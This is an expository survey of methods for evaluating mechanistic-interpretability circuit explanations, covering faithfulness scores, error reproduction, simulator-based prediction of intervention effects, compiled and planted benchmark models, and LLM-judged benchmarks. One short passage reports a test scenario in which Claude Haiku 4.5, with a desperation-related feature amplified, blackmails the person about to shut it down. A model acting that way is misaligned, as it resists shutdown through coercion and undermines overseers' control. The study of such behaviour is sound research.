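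This explanation would fail on ordinary prompts, because the model still writes "is" after "the woman". But Sutter and colleagues also found such "parasite features" in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. A good control is to change each direction separately. In the invented case, changing the gender neuron alone would have no effect, showing that the connection came from the map.

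### Circuits with good scores in 2026

Researchers often choose between circuits by picking the one with the higher faithfulness score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this picks the better circuit. They compared circuits of equal size, so that a larger one could not score higher simply by keeping more of the model. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. They judged which circuit was better by how often it reproduced the model's answer on 100 other prompts, or, for one task, by how often it gave a valid answer.

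They compared circuits found by four automatic methods on four language-model tasks. The circuit that did worse on the check scored higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. They also edited published circuits that people had found, swapping some components for others. When activations outside the circuit were replaced with activations from other prompts, the worse of two edited versions scored higher in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs, with an average shortfall of only 1 to 4 percentage points. Replacing them with zeros could give much worse results. On a task about completing a year, the worse version scored higher in 53.4% of pairs, with an average shortfall of 25.5 points.

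Some disagreement is natural, because a tiny change in probabilities can flip a close answer while a large change may flip none. The check also replaces everything outside the circuit, so it doesn't directly show which circuit the intact model uses. Geng and colleagues found a plausible cause of the mistake, which is that the replacements give the remaining components unusual inputs, and a circuit can score well because it still works on those inputs. When the researchers restored selected signals from the intact model, the preference reversed in 96 of 100 cases. They had selected those cases, so the result shows that unusual inputs can cause the mistake, but not how often they do.

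Researchers' choices can also determine whether two models seem to share a circuit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. From each model, they extracted a compact circuit, a wider graph that included surrounding components, and a graph pruned until it reached a fixed loss.

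The two models' circuits shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. Their top ten attention heads overlapped heavily, but much of that overlap came from how the software broke ties, and it fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke them at random. If the same 40 heads tie for ten places in both models, software that always takes the lowest-numbered heads will choose the same ten each time, while random choices will share only 2.5 on average. Without the random tie-breaking, the overlap could have supported the claim that both models used the same mechanism. Other findings were more stable, such as the order of several training conditions by circuit size, which stayed the same when the researchers repeated the extraction.

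### Asking a circuit to make the model's mistakes

A circuit that explains a model's behaviour should be wrong when the model is wrong, and in the same way. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measure this by splitting the prompts into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong:

$$A_{\text{ok}}=P(\text{same answer}\mid\text{model right}),\qquad A_{\text{err}}=P(\text{same answer}\mid\text{model wrong})$$

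The experiments used GPT-2 small on the task of naming the person who receives something, and replaced everything outside each circuit with its average value. The task has only two candidate names, so guessing at random would reproduce half of the model's errors.

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
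| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

A faithfulness above 1 means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Such a circuit unsurprisingly fails to reproduce the model's mistakes, so it explains them poorly. An overall average would barely reflect this failure. In a later test set of 26,000 prompts, the model made 225 errors, so a circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time without explaining any of the errors.

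Zhang and colleagues then searched for what the hand-made circuit had left out. They added 63 combinations of attention head and token position, which raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on prompts not used in the search. Agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Because correct answers greatly outnumber errors, this was a net loss of about 106 prompts, compared with a gain of about 137 errors. Random additions of the same size and a fixed bias towards one kind of answer both did worse. They could also trace some mistakes through the added parts, including one where the model chose "Courtney" instead of "Sara".

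Part of the gap may come from questions where the model's choice was close. If a model only slightly prefers the wrong name, almost any disturbance can change its answer. On a set of science questions, one Llama circuit agreed with 80.0% of the model's correct answers, but with only 46.7% of the correct answers that were about as close as the model's errors. It reproduced 54.9% of the errors, so it did no worse on errors than on equally close correct answers. On the name task, however, a gap remained for every circuit even when the compared answers were equally close.

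Reproducing errors also doesn't prove that an explanation is right. In one comparison, making the wrong name more likely reproduced at least as many errors as replacing the outside activations with values from prompts the model got wrong. Zhang and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient. It can still distinguish between circuits that do equally well on ordinary scores.

### Stating what a pass supports

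It doesn't always matter which explanation is true. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but predict the same experiments. If someone only wants to predict or control a network under the conditions they tested, any explanation that passes the test may be enough. The choice matters when they move to new conditions. In the even-or-odd network, knowing whether the nodes store whole numbers would help someone predict how easily it could learn to report the sum. The published name circuit might adequately explain how GPT-2 gets the name right but be no help in finding out why it sometimes gets it wrong.

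Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend that researchers state this limit in their claims. Each claim should give the quantity measured (the estimand), the interventions the claim covers, and the explanations the evidence can't distinguish (the equivalence class). A quantity is identifiable up to such a class if it is the same for every explanation in the class but differs between classes. Measuring that quantity therefore identifies the right class, but not which explanation in the class is right.

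Different claims about why a model refuses requests need different evidence. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, the layer contains that information but may not compute the refusal. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, the activations affect refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the change would work against new ways of tricking the model. A claim about what would have made the model refuse one particular request needs even stronger evidence, and it wouldn't automatically extend to other requests.

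Joshi and colleagues note that ablating a circuit shows the effect of that ablation on the tested prompts, not that the behaviour has only one possible location. Using more kinds of intervention can narrow the set of explanations that fit the results.

For the Dallas prompt, the intervention would be to swap the Texas features for California ones, and the quantity would be whether Claude 3.5 Haiku then answers with California's capital. The equivalence class would include every explanation in which the model can use the state to find the capital, no matter how much of its ordinary answer comes from memory.

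## Scoring an explanation by the intervention effects it predicts

Someone who understands how a network produces an answer should be able to say what will happen when a researcher changes part of it. A circuit explanation can therefore earn its score by how well it helps a reader predict the effects of interventions. The procedure has three steps:

1. Researchers choose interventions whose results the explanation's author has not seen. For each one they fix the prompt, the node, the kind of change and its strength.
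2. A simulator, which can be a language model or a person, reads the explanation and a description of each intervention, and predicts the result.
3. The researchers run the interventions and compare the results with the predictions.

An interchange intervention also tests a prediction, but a researcher first rewrites the explanation as a causal model and can resolve its ambiguities while doing so. In this method, the simulator works from the text as written. If the text is too vague to support a prediction, the simulator has to guess, which lowers the score.

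### What to predict, and how to compare it

The simplest prediction is whether an intervention will change the model's top answer. The share of correct predictions is a misleading score when most interventions leave that answer unchanged. Arora and colleagues ablated 25 supernodes, one at a time, on a version of the Dallas prompt, and only one ablation changed the top answer. A simulator that always predicted "no change" would be right 96% of the time.

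Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the changed and unchanged cases, which penalizes a simulator that always predicts no change. Such a simulator gets 0.98 on the unchanged cases and 0 on the one changed case, so its macro F1 is 0.49. Researchers can also ask the simulator to predict the new answer, which is much harder to get right by luck.

In a ranking test, the simulator sees several nodes and puts them in order, starting with the one most likely to have a given effect. If there are $n$ nodes and the simulator puts the correct one in place $r$, the normalised rank is

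$$\frac{r-1}{n-1}$$

This is 0 if the correct node comes first and 1 if it comes last. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, whatever the number of nodes.

For sizes of effect, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give a definition that carries over to circuits. Let $\Delta\ell_y$ be the measured change in the model's raw score for a word $y$, and $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ the predicted change. The two agree, within a tolerance $\xi$, if

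$$|\Delta\ell_y-\hat{\Delta}\ell_y|\le\xi$$

The simulator has to predict the effect from the explanation alone, before anyone runs the intervention. In an invented example, it predicts that ablating "Texas" will lower the score of "Austin" by 5 and that ablating "Dallas" will lower it by 1. The measured drops are 3 and 1.5, so the predictions are off by 2 and 0.5, a mean error of 1.25. Always predicting no effect would give a mean error of 2.25, so the simulator's error is 44% lower.

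Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, a company that builds models meant to be interpretable from the start. Its Steerling-8B adds the contributions of individual concepts and a remainder that belongs to no concept to get its score for each word, so the predicted effect of editing a concept is exact by design. But a correct number doesn't show that the label is right. In the paper's example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. The number attached to the variable correctly gives the effect of changing it, even though the label omits gender. A test of the wording therefore has to withhold such numbers from the simulator.

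### How much of the score is due to the explanation

Suppose that a simulator reads an explanation and correctly predicts 15 of 20 interventions. That sounds respectable until the same simulator gets 13 right without the explanation. Only 2 correct predictions are owed to the text, out of the 7 that were there to be gained:

$$\frac{15-13}{20-13}=\frac{2}{7}\approx 29\%$$

Even the net gain of 2 correct predictions may be luck. The explanation might have corrected 3 predictions and spoiled 1. If it were useless and each changed prediction were equally likely to get better or worse, at least 3 of the 4 would get better 31% of the time. With ten times as many interventions and the same proportions (30 corrected and 10 spoiled), the chance would be about 0.1%. Twenty interventions are too few to distinguish a difference of this size from luck.

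Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured this kind of difference for language models' explanations of their own answers. Judges saw a yes-or-no question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to an altered question, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanations raised accuracy by 30 to 32 percentage points for a weaker judge and by 15 to 16 for a stronger one.

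The stronger judge had less room to improve, so its smaller gain doesn't mean that the explanations were half as good. When the altered question included extra background facts, it was already right 62.7% of the time without an explanation, compared with 40.5% for the weaker judge. The results also depended on how Hong and Roth altered the questions. The weaker judge usually gained most when they replaced a key term with a related one, while the stronger judge did well when they changed words such as "some" and "all".

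Hong and Roth changed the questions rather than the model's activations, but the same problem would arise with circuits. The gain in accuracy from an explanation also depends on the simulator and the choice of interventions, so the accuracies with and without the explanation are worth reporting separately.

### Choosing between features that look alike

A plausible label can be nearly useless for predicting the effect of an intervention. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report preliminary results, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, on two features that were active when they asked a model for the color of grass. Both features are in the middle layers, respond to the word "green" and promote words for green, so anyone labelling them from this evidence would call both "green". Suppressing one changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other did not change it.

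The researchers then looked at which later features each feature feeds, ranking the connections by strength and giving more weight to pairs that tend to be active together. The feature that had no effect on the answer mostly feeds features for hex codes, the numerical codes that web pages use for colors. The other feeds features for naming colors, including one that promotes the word "green".

This led to a new prediction that the first feature should matter when the answer is itself a hex code. The model answers 00FF00 when asked for the hex value of green. Suppressing the first feature changed the answer to 0000FF, which is blue. The label "green" was correct for both features, but only their connections showed which question each one would affect.

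Goel and colleagues then collected 10 groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely to be that one. It ranked each group repeatedly, with the right feature appearing twice in each position on the list it was given, so favouring the first item couldn't improve its results.

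| What Opus 4.7 saw for each feature | Normalised rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most strongly | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus the later features it feeds | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four features, guessing would give the right one an average rank of 2.5. With activating text, the usual basis for a label, the average rank was 2.4 (a score of 0.457), only 9% of the way from guessing to a perfect ranking. With all three kinds of evidence together, it was 2.1 (a score of 0.355), or 29% of the way.

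The result is fragile because moving the right feature from last place to first in one of the 10 groups would shift the average by about 0.1, roughly the whole difference between the first and last rows. Goel and colleagues give no margins of error. They also picked the groups because the usual evidence fails to separate the features, so 0.457 doesn't measure how well activating text works in general. Opus read lists of evidence rather than a finished explanation, so the test is evidence only about what an explanation should include, which is what each node acts on as well as what activates it.

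A second case suggests that this matters outside questions about color. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. One fed features for acting on desperation, while the others fed features for talking about it. In their test scenario, the model could blackmail the person about to shut it down, but it normally refuses. It did resort to blackmail when they amplified the first feature, but not when they amplified the others.

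### Removing supernodes from the Dallas circuit

Arora and colleagues come closer to testing a complete circuit with their ablations, because ADAG had already labelled every supernode. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and zeroed the neurons in one supernode at a time.

| Ablated supernode | Probability of "Austin" | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | |
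| capital city first token | at most 0.2% | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| Dallas Texas | 52.7% | Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| capital city initiation | 87.9% | Texas 9.3% |
| not[southern capitals] | 98.4% | Texas 1.2% |
| Any of the other 21 | 94.1% to 96.9% | |

Arora and colleagues write that the notable effects align with the descriptions and that the labels are accurate. They judged this after seeing the results, and the paper records no predictions from before the ablations. The labels weren't tailored to fit the results, because they were written first, by a pipeline that doesn't use ablation results. But nobody had to say in advance what would count as a failure. From the label "capital city first token", a reader could predict that ablation would make "Austin" less likely, but not whether "Texas", "Dallas" or another city would replace it. The label "Dallas Texas" gives no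 reason to expect Oklahoma.

The ablations were also less independent of the labels than they look. To describe a supernode's outputs, the explainer uses the estimated contribution $O_j$ of each of its neurons to the score of each possible next word $j$. Each $O_j$ is also the standard linear estimate of how much setting the neuron to zero will lower that score. The explainer's input therefore included approximate ablation results for the same prompts the researchers used in the ablations. A stricter test would use prompts that were not used to write the labels.

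The published tables are detailed enough to check some predictions in retrospect. Six supernodes in the Dallas circuit have labels that begin with "not" and name a group of capitals that includes Austin, so removing any of them should make "Austin" more likely. Its probability rose in two cases, stayed at 96.5% in two, and fell to 95.3% in the other two.

Four of the six supernodes also appear in the circuit for a prompt whose correct answer is Atlanta, though the model prefers "Georgia". Several ablations barely changed the output, leaving "Georgia" near 63% and "Atlanta" near 34%, so these are presumably the probabilities without any intervention. Removing any of the four supernodes should have made "Atlanta" more likely, but its probability was lower in every case, and only 15.9% when "not[direct capital answers]" was removed.

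The longer descriptions of these four supernodes could still be true. They mention suppressing the names of states as well as capitals, so removing one of the supernodes might raise the scores of both "Georgia" and "Atlanta" but raise "Georgia" more, and the probability of "Atlanta" would then fall. Even so, a reader couldn't tell from the descriptions which answer would become more likely.

One label did much better on this prompt. Ablating "state name bias" was the only intervention that put "Atlanta" on top, with 43.6% against 34.0% for "Georgia". Most people wouldn't expect an ablation to correct the model's answer, but it makes sense if the ablated part pushes the model towards naming states. This is therefore better evidence for the label than a correct prediction that removing "Dallas Texas" lowers the probability of "Austin". The label was less helpful on a prompt about California.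 The same ablation left "Sacramento" at 74.2%, while most others left it above 92%, and it raised "Los" (presumably the start of "Los Angeles") to 14.6%.

In the larger Qwen3 32B, ablating a supernode labeled "Sacramento S-capitals" cut the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1.0%. Someone relying on the label would have expected the supernode to be irrelevant to Dallas. Arora and colleagues call it a broad capitals supernode in their discussion, and that description would have led to the right prediction.

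They also ran ADAG on two-digit addition in Llama. For 18 + 24, they tried zeroing and doubling each supernode in the circuit, and the top answer was 42 every time. If a simulator had to predict only whether the top answer would change, it could score 100% by always answering "no", and every explanation would look equally good. The smaller changes in probability are more informative. Zeroing "correct even operand sums" slightly raised the probability of the odd numbers 41 and 43 (2.8% and 1.5%), while zeroing "correct even sums" raised that of the even numbers 40 and 44 (7.8% and 0.6%). The two supernodes therefore seem to have different functions, even though their labels are nearly the same.

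### Predictions that need no explanation

A model can also learn to predict the effects of interventions without reading an explanation of the circuit. Li and colleagues, whose work on labels came up earlier, trained Qwen3-8B to predict the results of interchange interventions. In a typical case, the target model reads "Paris is the capital of", but its activations at one token position, in one of four blocks of layers, are replaced with those from "Rome is the capital of". The predictor gets the original prompt, the location of the replacement and the new activations, and must predict whether the output will change and, if so, to what. In half of the cases, the output changes.

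| Predictor of Qwen3-8B | Whether it changes (macro F1) | Content of the output | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 80.2 | 71.0% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 73.9 | 65.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 24.4 | 18.8% | 5.0% |

Li and colleagues interpret the gap between the trained models as a sign that a model has some privileged access to its own workings. Both trained models did well without a label or a claim about how one node acts on another, which matters more for scoring explanations. They may have learned regularities that no one has written down, such as which layers usually matter at which positions.

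A predictor trained on thousands of intervention results is a demanding baseline, because it shows how much of an intervention's outcome can be predicted at all. It would be a poor simulator, though, because it could score well while ignoring the explanation. A simulator used to score explanations should therefore not have been trained on interventions in the network under test.

Li and colleagues also asked the models to predict how removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would affect the answer. The untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. It gave the right output for 96.4% of the questions where the answer stayed the same and for 10.3% of those where the answer changed. An average over both groups would hide its low accuracy on the second, which contains the cases of interest.

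### Shortcuts, leaks and controls

An untrained simulator can also use shortcuts. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that read explanations of a text classifier, such as one that sorts biographies by profession, and predicted the classifier's outputs. The researchers balanced the test so that the classifier was wrong on half of the texts. A simulator that always named the correct category would score 50%.

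On several datasets, simulators scored over 70% when given only the category names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. Matching the classifier's correct answers can contribute at most 50 of those percentage points, so the simulators must have reproduced at least 40% of its mistakes. Some texts probably mislead both kinds of model. Adding explanations usually changed few predictions.

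The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference to the simulators' scores. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained the "dentist" category with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another used "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor". Simulators averaged 0.712 with both explanations.

Hiding the category names, so that the simulator has to choose between labels like "Class_0" and "Class_1", does not solve this problem if the explanation reveals the names. Poché and colleagues tested a deliberately empty explanation, which matched each label to its category name (Class_0 to "surgeon", for example) but contained no information about how the classifier reaches a decision. It beat every real explanation method, because the simulator could use the names to classify the texts by itself.

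These experiments don't show that simulators ignore explanations altogether, because the gains, though small, were often statistically significant. They were clearest on a difficult task with similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance. All the simulators had 15 billion parameters or fewer and answered without step-by-step reasoning, and one of the four behaved differently from the rest. A stronger simulator might make better use of an explanation, but it would also know more about the task beforehand, so the shortcut might not become less of a problem.

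The Dallas prompt is one of the worst tests for a circuit explanation. A capable language model can name the capitals of Texas and California, and its training data may well include descriptions of this circuit. Telling it that a researcher replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones also gives it the labels, so it can predict "Sacramento" without an explanation.

Researchers can instead describe the intervention neutrally, for example by saying that node 14 takes the value it had on another prompt. The explanation then has to specify that node 14 represents the state. This is a fair test of the label, but the simulator might be able to predict the effect from a list of labels and familiar facts about cities, states and capitals, without any account of how the nodes interact. An explanation that mentions the model's answer could also raise the score without describing any step correctly.

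Several controls can separate these possibilities. In each, the simulator predicts the effects of the same interventions from a different text, and the texts should be about equally long where possible. The last column continues the invented example with 20 interventions.

| What the simulator reads | What it can still use | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Its own knowledge of the task | 13 |
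| The labels, shuffled among the nodes | The topic, but not which node does what | 13 |
| A sentence that only names the model's answer | The answer | 14 |
| Correct labels, with the connections between them rearranged | What each node stands for | 14 |
| The full explanation | Labels and connections | 15 |

In this example, the simulator makes 13 correct predictions out of 20 with no explanation, 14 with the node labels, and 15 when the explanation also describes how the nodes act on one another. The labels help no more than naming the answer does. Reporting only "15 out of 20" would credit the explanation with 13 predictions that the simulator could make unaided.

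A sensible baseline for a pipeline like ADAG would use only the estimated contributions $O_j$, without any words. If this baseline predicts the effects of ablations as well as the explanation does, the text may still be easier to read, but it doesn't improve the prediction.

The other control is to choose interventions with surprising outcomes. These are the most useful because general knowledge gives the wrong prediction, so the simulator needs a good explanation to get them right. Qwen's "Sacramento S-capitals" supernode and Llama's "state name bias" would be good test items. So would any prompt on which the model relies on a memorised answer, because a simulator that assumes two-step reasoning will mispredict the effect of the California swap.

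Selecting surprising cases can make a worthless explanation look useful. Suppose that a simulator without an explanation answers 100 yes-or-no items by coin toss, and a researcher keeps the 50 or so that it got wrong. On a second run, it will get about half of these right by chance. If it is given a worthless explanation for that run, the explanation will seem to have raised accuracy from 0 to 50%. The researcher should choose the items with one set of runs, or with a different simulator, and then measure the baseline again. The set should also include some unsurprising outcomes, or the simulator could do well by always predicting something odd.

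### How strong the intervention is

An explanation can predict the direction of an effect correctly without predicting when the effect will be large enough to change the answer. In the earlier example, the chain contributed 3 to the score of "Austin" and memory contributed 5, and swapping in California changed the answer at double strength but not at normal strength. The answer changes once the strength exceeds the ratio of memory's contribution to the chain's, which is 5/3, or about 1.7 times normal. A simulator that predicts "Sacramento" is right only above that threshold, even though the network and the explanation are the same at every strength. The simulator can't work out the threshold from the explanation, because the sentence about Dallas, Texas and Austin doesn't give the size of either contribution.

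Interventions can be held to equal strength, but equal strength can be defined in several ways. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, compared these definitions on sentences where a model has to choose between "is" and "are". They took the activations of a fixed group of features from a sentence with a singular subject and inserted them into one with a plural subject, or the reverse. They used two methods of computing the features' activations and rescaled the second intervention to match the strength of the first.

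One version matched the two interventions by the total size of the change to the activations. Another adjusted the second intervention until it changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount as the first, measured by KL divergence. On 304 new inputs to Llama 3.1 8B, the first intervention made the model prefer the other verb form in 175 cases. When the sizes were matched, the second intervention failed in 11 of those cases and succeeded on one other input, where the first had failed. When the effects on the probabilities were matched, the two interventions had the same outcome on all 304 inputs.

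Twelve changed outcomes out of 304 is only about 4%, but a good explanation might improve predictions by only 10 percentage points, as in the invented example with 15 and 13 correct. On a small set of 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", the two interventions agreed most closely when Zhang and colleagues matched the size of the change separately at each token, rather than the effect on the probabilities.

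Matching by effect also requires a researcher to find the right strength by running the intervention on the test prompt and looking at the output, which is what the simulator is supposed to predict. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat matching by effect as a diagnostic. For scoring an explanation, it is safer to choose a few strengths in advance and have the simulator predict the result at each one. An explanation that gets the direction right but the threshold wrong will then pass at some strengths and fail at others, and a score based on the size of the effect will show how far off it was.

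## Checking explanations against models whose mechanism is known

When an explanation of a circuit in Claude or Llama passes a test, researchers can't confirm that it is correct, because nobody knows for certain what those models do. Researchers can instead test explanations on a network built around a mechanism they chose. Sharkey and colleagues list two ways to build one. A compiler can write a transformer's weights directly from a known program, producing a compiled model, or researchers can train a transformer so that chosen parts carry out the program, producing a planted model. In both cases, a judge can compare an explanation with the program.

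### From a program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler for RASP, a small programming language whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer. Every variable in RASP is a list with one value for each token. Some operations change each value separately, as an MLP layer does, and others average values from several positions, as an attention head does.

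The network from the HyVE experiments that computes the running fraction of x's has a program with three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 if not. For each position, the second selects that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over them. For the input x, a, c, x, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the averages are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

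Tracr turns a program like this into weights in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of which variables depend on which.
2. It works out every value each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
3. It translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-built parts.
4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that each variable is ready before another part needs it.
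5. It gives each variable its own directions in the activations, which no other variable may use.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The compiled running-fraction model has 14 numbers at each token position. Twelve represent the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The first MLP layer writes `is_x`, and the second attention layer writes `frac_prevs`. The other two layers do nothing and exist only because a transformer alternates between attention and MLP layers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reports that compiled models often have more layers than they need and larger embeddings than ordinary transformers.

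Anyone who looked at these activations could read the mechanism directly from them, so a compiled model is a very easy test. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a matrix to compress the activations into fewer dimensions. The running-fraction model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed model for sorting numbers also got nearly every answer right, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original model. The original represented each number's target position as one of several separate categories, but the compressed model seems to represent it as a single quantity, so the program no longer describes the model's mechanism exactly.

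### Training a network to follow the program

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train a new transformer, with up to four attention heads per layer, to behave like the compiled model both in ordinary runs and under interventions. Before training, they fix the alignment map, which matches each MLP in the compiled model to the MLP in the same layer of the new one, and each attention head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer. In the running-fraction model that Khan and colleagues describe, `is_x` belongs to the first MLP layer and `frac_prevs` to one head in the second layer. All other nodes are supposed to have no influence on the answer.

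The method, strict interchange intervention training, combines three losses. In the notation used earlier, with base input $b$, source input $c$ and correct output $y_b$, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{interchange}}=\ell\big(\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow c}(b),\ \mathcal{N}_{\Pi_X\leftarrow c}(b)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strictness}}=\ell\big(y_b,\ \mathcal{N}_{V\leftarrow c}(b)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}}=\ell\big(y_b,\ \mathcal{N}(b)\big)$$

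Here $\ell$ measures how far apart two outputs are, $X$ is a variable of the program, and $V$ is a node that the alignment map assigns to no variable. The table shows what each loss requires when the base input is c, x, a and the source input is x, x, a.

| Loss | Activations copied from the source | Required output | What the loss prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | First MLP layer | 1, 1, 2/3 | Using the assigned parts differently from the program |
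| Strictness | A node outside the circuit | 0, 1/2, 1/3 | Doing part of the work elsewhere |
| Behaviour | None | 0, 1/2, 1/3 | Doing well under interventions but badly in ordinary runs |

The interchange loss alone does not stop nodes outside the circuit from affecting the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes $3x+2$. Suppose the assigned node holds $3x$ and two spare nodes hold $x$ and $-x$. The network adds all three and then adds 2, so on the input 1 it gives 5. If the assigned node takes its value from the input 4 instead, the network gives $12+1-1+2=14$, as the program requires, because the spare nodes cancel. But if only the first spare node takes its value from the input 4, the output changes from 5 to 8. The strictness loss penalises this change. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks without that loss, nodes outside the circuit often affected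 the output.

They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the required output on 100% of validation inputs. At first they swapped only one spare node at a time, so two spare nodes could carry the same information and one could act as a backup when the other changed. For the 69 models they added later, they swapped each spare node with 50% probability, so several often changed together.

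The 100% figures overstate how reliable the answer key is. Gupta and colleagues took the running-fraction model, one of the original 16, and replaced every node outside the circuit with its average. None of the model's answers then came within 0.05 of the correct fraction, while 84.1% came within 0.25 and 98.9% within 0.5. The last figure is not evidence for the circuit, because always answering 0.5 would score 100%.

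Averaging any single node outside the circuit had changed at most 9% of the answers, so the damage came from changing them all at once. Gupta and colleagues point out that such a large change can push a model's activations outside their normal range, which would also happen in an ordinary model. Backups are another possible cause. The models that choose among categories kept more of their accuracy in the same test, between 63% and 100%. The "known" circuit of the running example, however, would fail by the usual measure of circuit faithfulness.

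### Grading explanations against the program

InterpBench provides programs and the locations of their variables, but no written explanations. In June 2026, Khan and colleagues added explanations to 84 of its models, creating a benchmark called AgenticInterpBench. For each component, they used the alignment map to find the line of the program that the component carries out, then wrote a short note on what it does and chose one of five tags.

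| Tag | What the component does | Part of the network | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms each value separately | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | MLP | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | Attention head | 32 |
| Indicator | Detects a property and gives a yes-or-no signal | MLP | 15 |
| Router | Moves a value from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

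There are 163 components in total. In the running-fraction model, the first MLP layer is labeled an indicator, with a note that it computes whether each token is an x. The attention head is labeled an aggregator, with a note that it combines the earlier positions into a fraction.

A system under test receives the circuit and five examples of the task's inputs and outputs. It chooses a tag and writes a description for each component, then says what task the whole network performs. The tags need no judge because they either match or don't. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each compare every description with the reference note and score it 0 for wrong, 1 for partially correct or 2 for correct. One description that scored 0 said that a head mainly preserved local information at positions containing a "c", when the head actually counts how often each token has appeared so far. The judges mark the description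 of the overall task as right or wrong.

Khan and colleagues keep the lower of the two judges' scores because they consider it worse to reward a false claim than to undervalue an incomplete one. With GPT-5.4 as the explainer, one judge accepted 73% of the task descriptions and the other 67%, but both accepted only 63%, so they disagreed on about 14% of the tasks. Each judge rated its own model's task descriptions slightly higher than the other judge did, though both ranked the four models in the same order.

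Two graduate students graded a sample of 10 tasks and 17 components for all four models, without knowing which model wrote what. They agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.83 for component descriptions and 0.96 for tasks), and the lower of their two scores agreed well with the lower of the judges' scores (0.76 and 0.80). The judges therefore seem adequate for deciding whether a description matches the reference note, which is easier than deciding whether it is true of the network.

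HyVE, which forms and tests a hypothesis about each component, got these results with four language models. The description scores are rescaled to a maximum of 1.

| Language model | Tags | Component descriptions | Task descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

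Correct tags provide little evidence that a system has identified what a component does, because most of them can be guessed from whether the component is an MLP or an attention head, which is information the system has. Three of the tags apply only to MLPs. Always guessing "mapper" would get 44% of the tags right, but guessing "mapper" for every MLP and "aggregator" for every head would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. Qwen, at 67%, is barely above that, and Claude, the best of the four, closes 42% of the gap between 64% and a perfect score.

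An average description score of 0.59 also doesn't determine what share of the descriptions are fully correct. For Gemini, that share could be anywhere from 18%, if all the others were partially correct, to 59%, if all the others were wrong.

### Right about the task, wrong about the parts

Gemini scored 0.83 for identifying tasks but only 0.59 for describing components. Part of this gap could come from the scoring. The task score counts each circuit once, but the description score counts each component once, so a circuit with ten components affects the description score ten times as much as a circuit with one. If large circuits are harder to explain, this weighting lowers the description score more than the task score.

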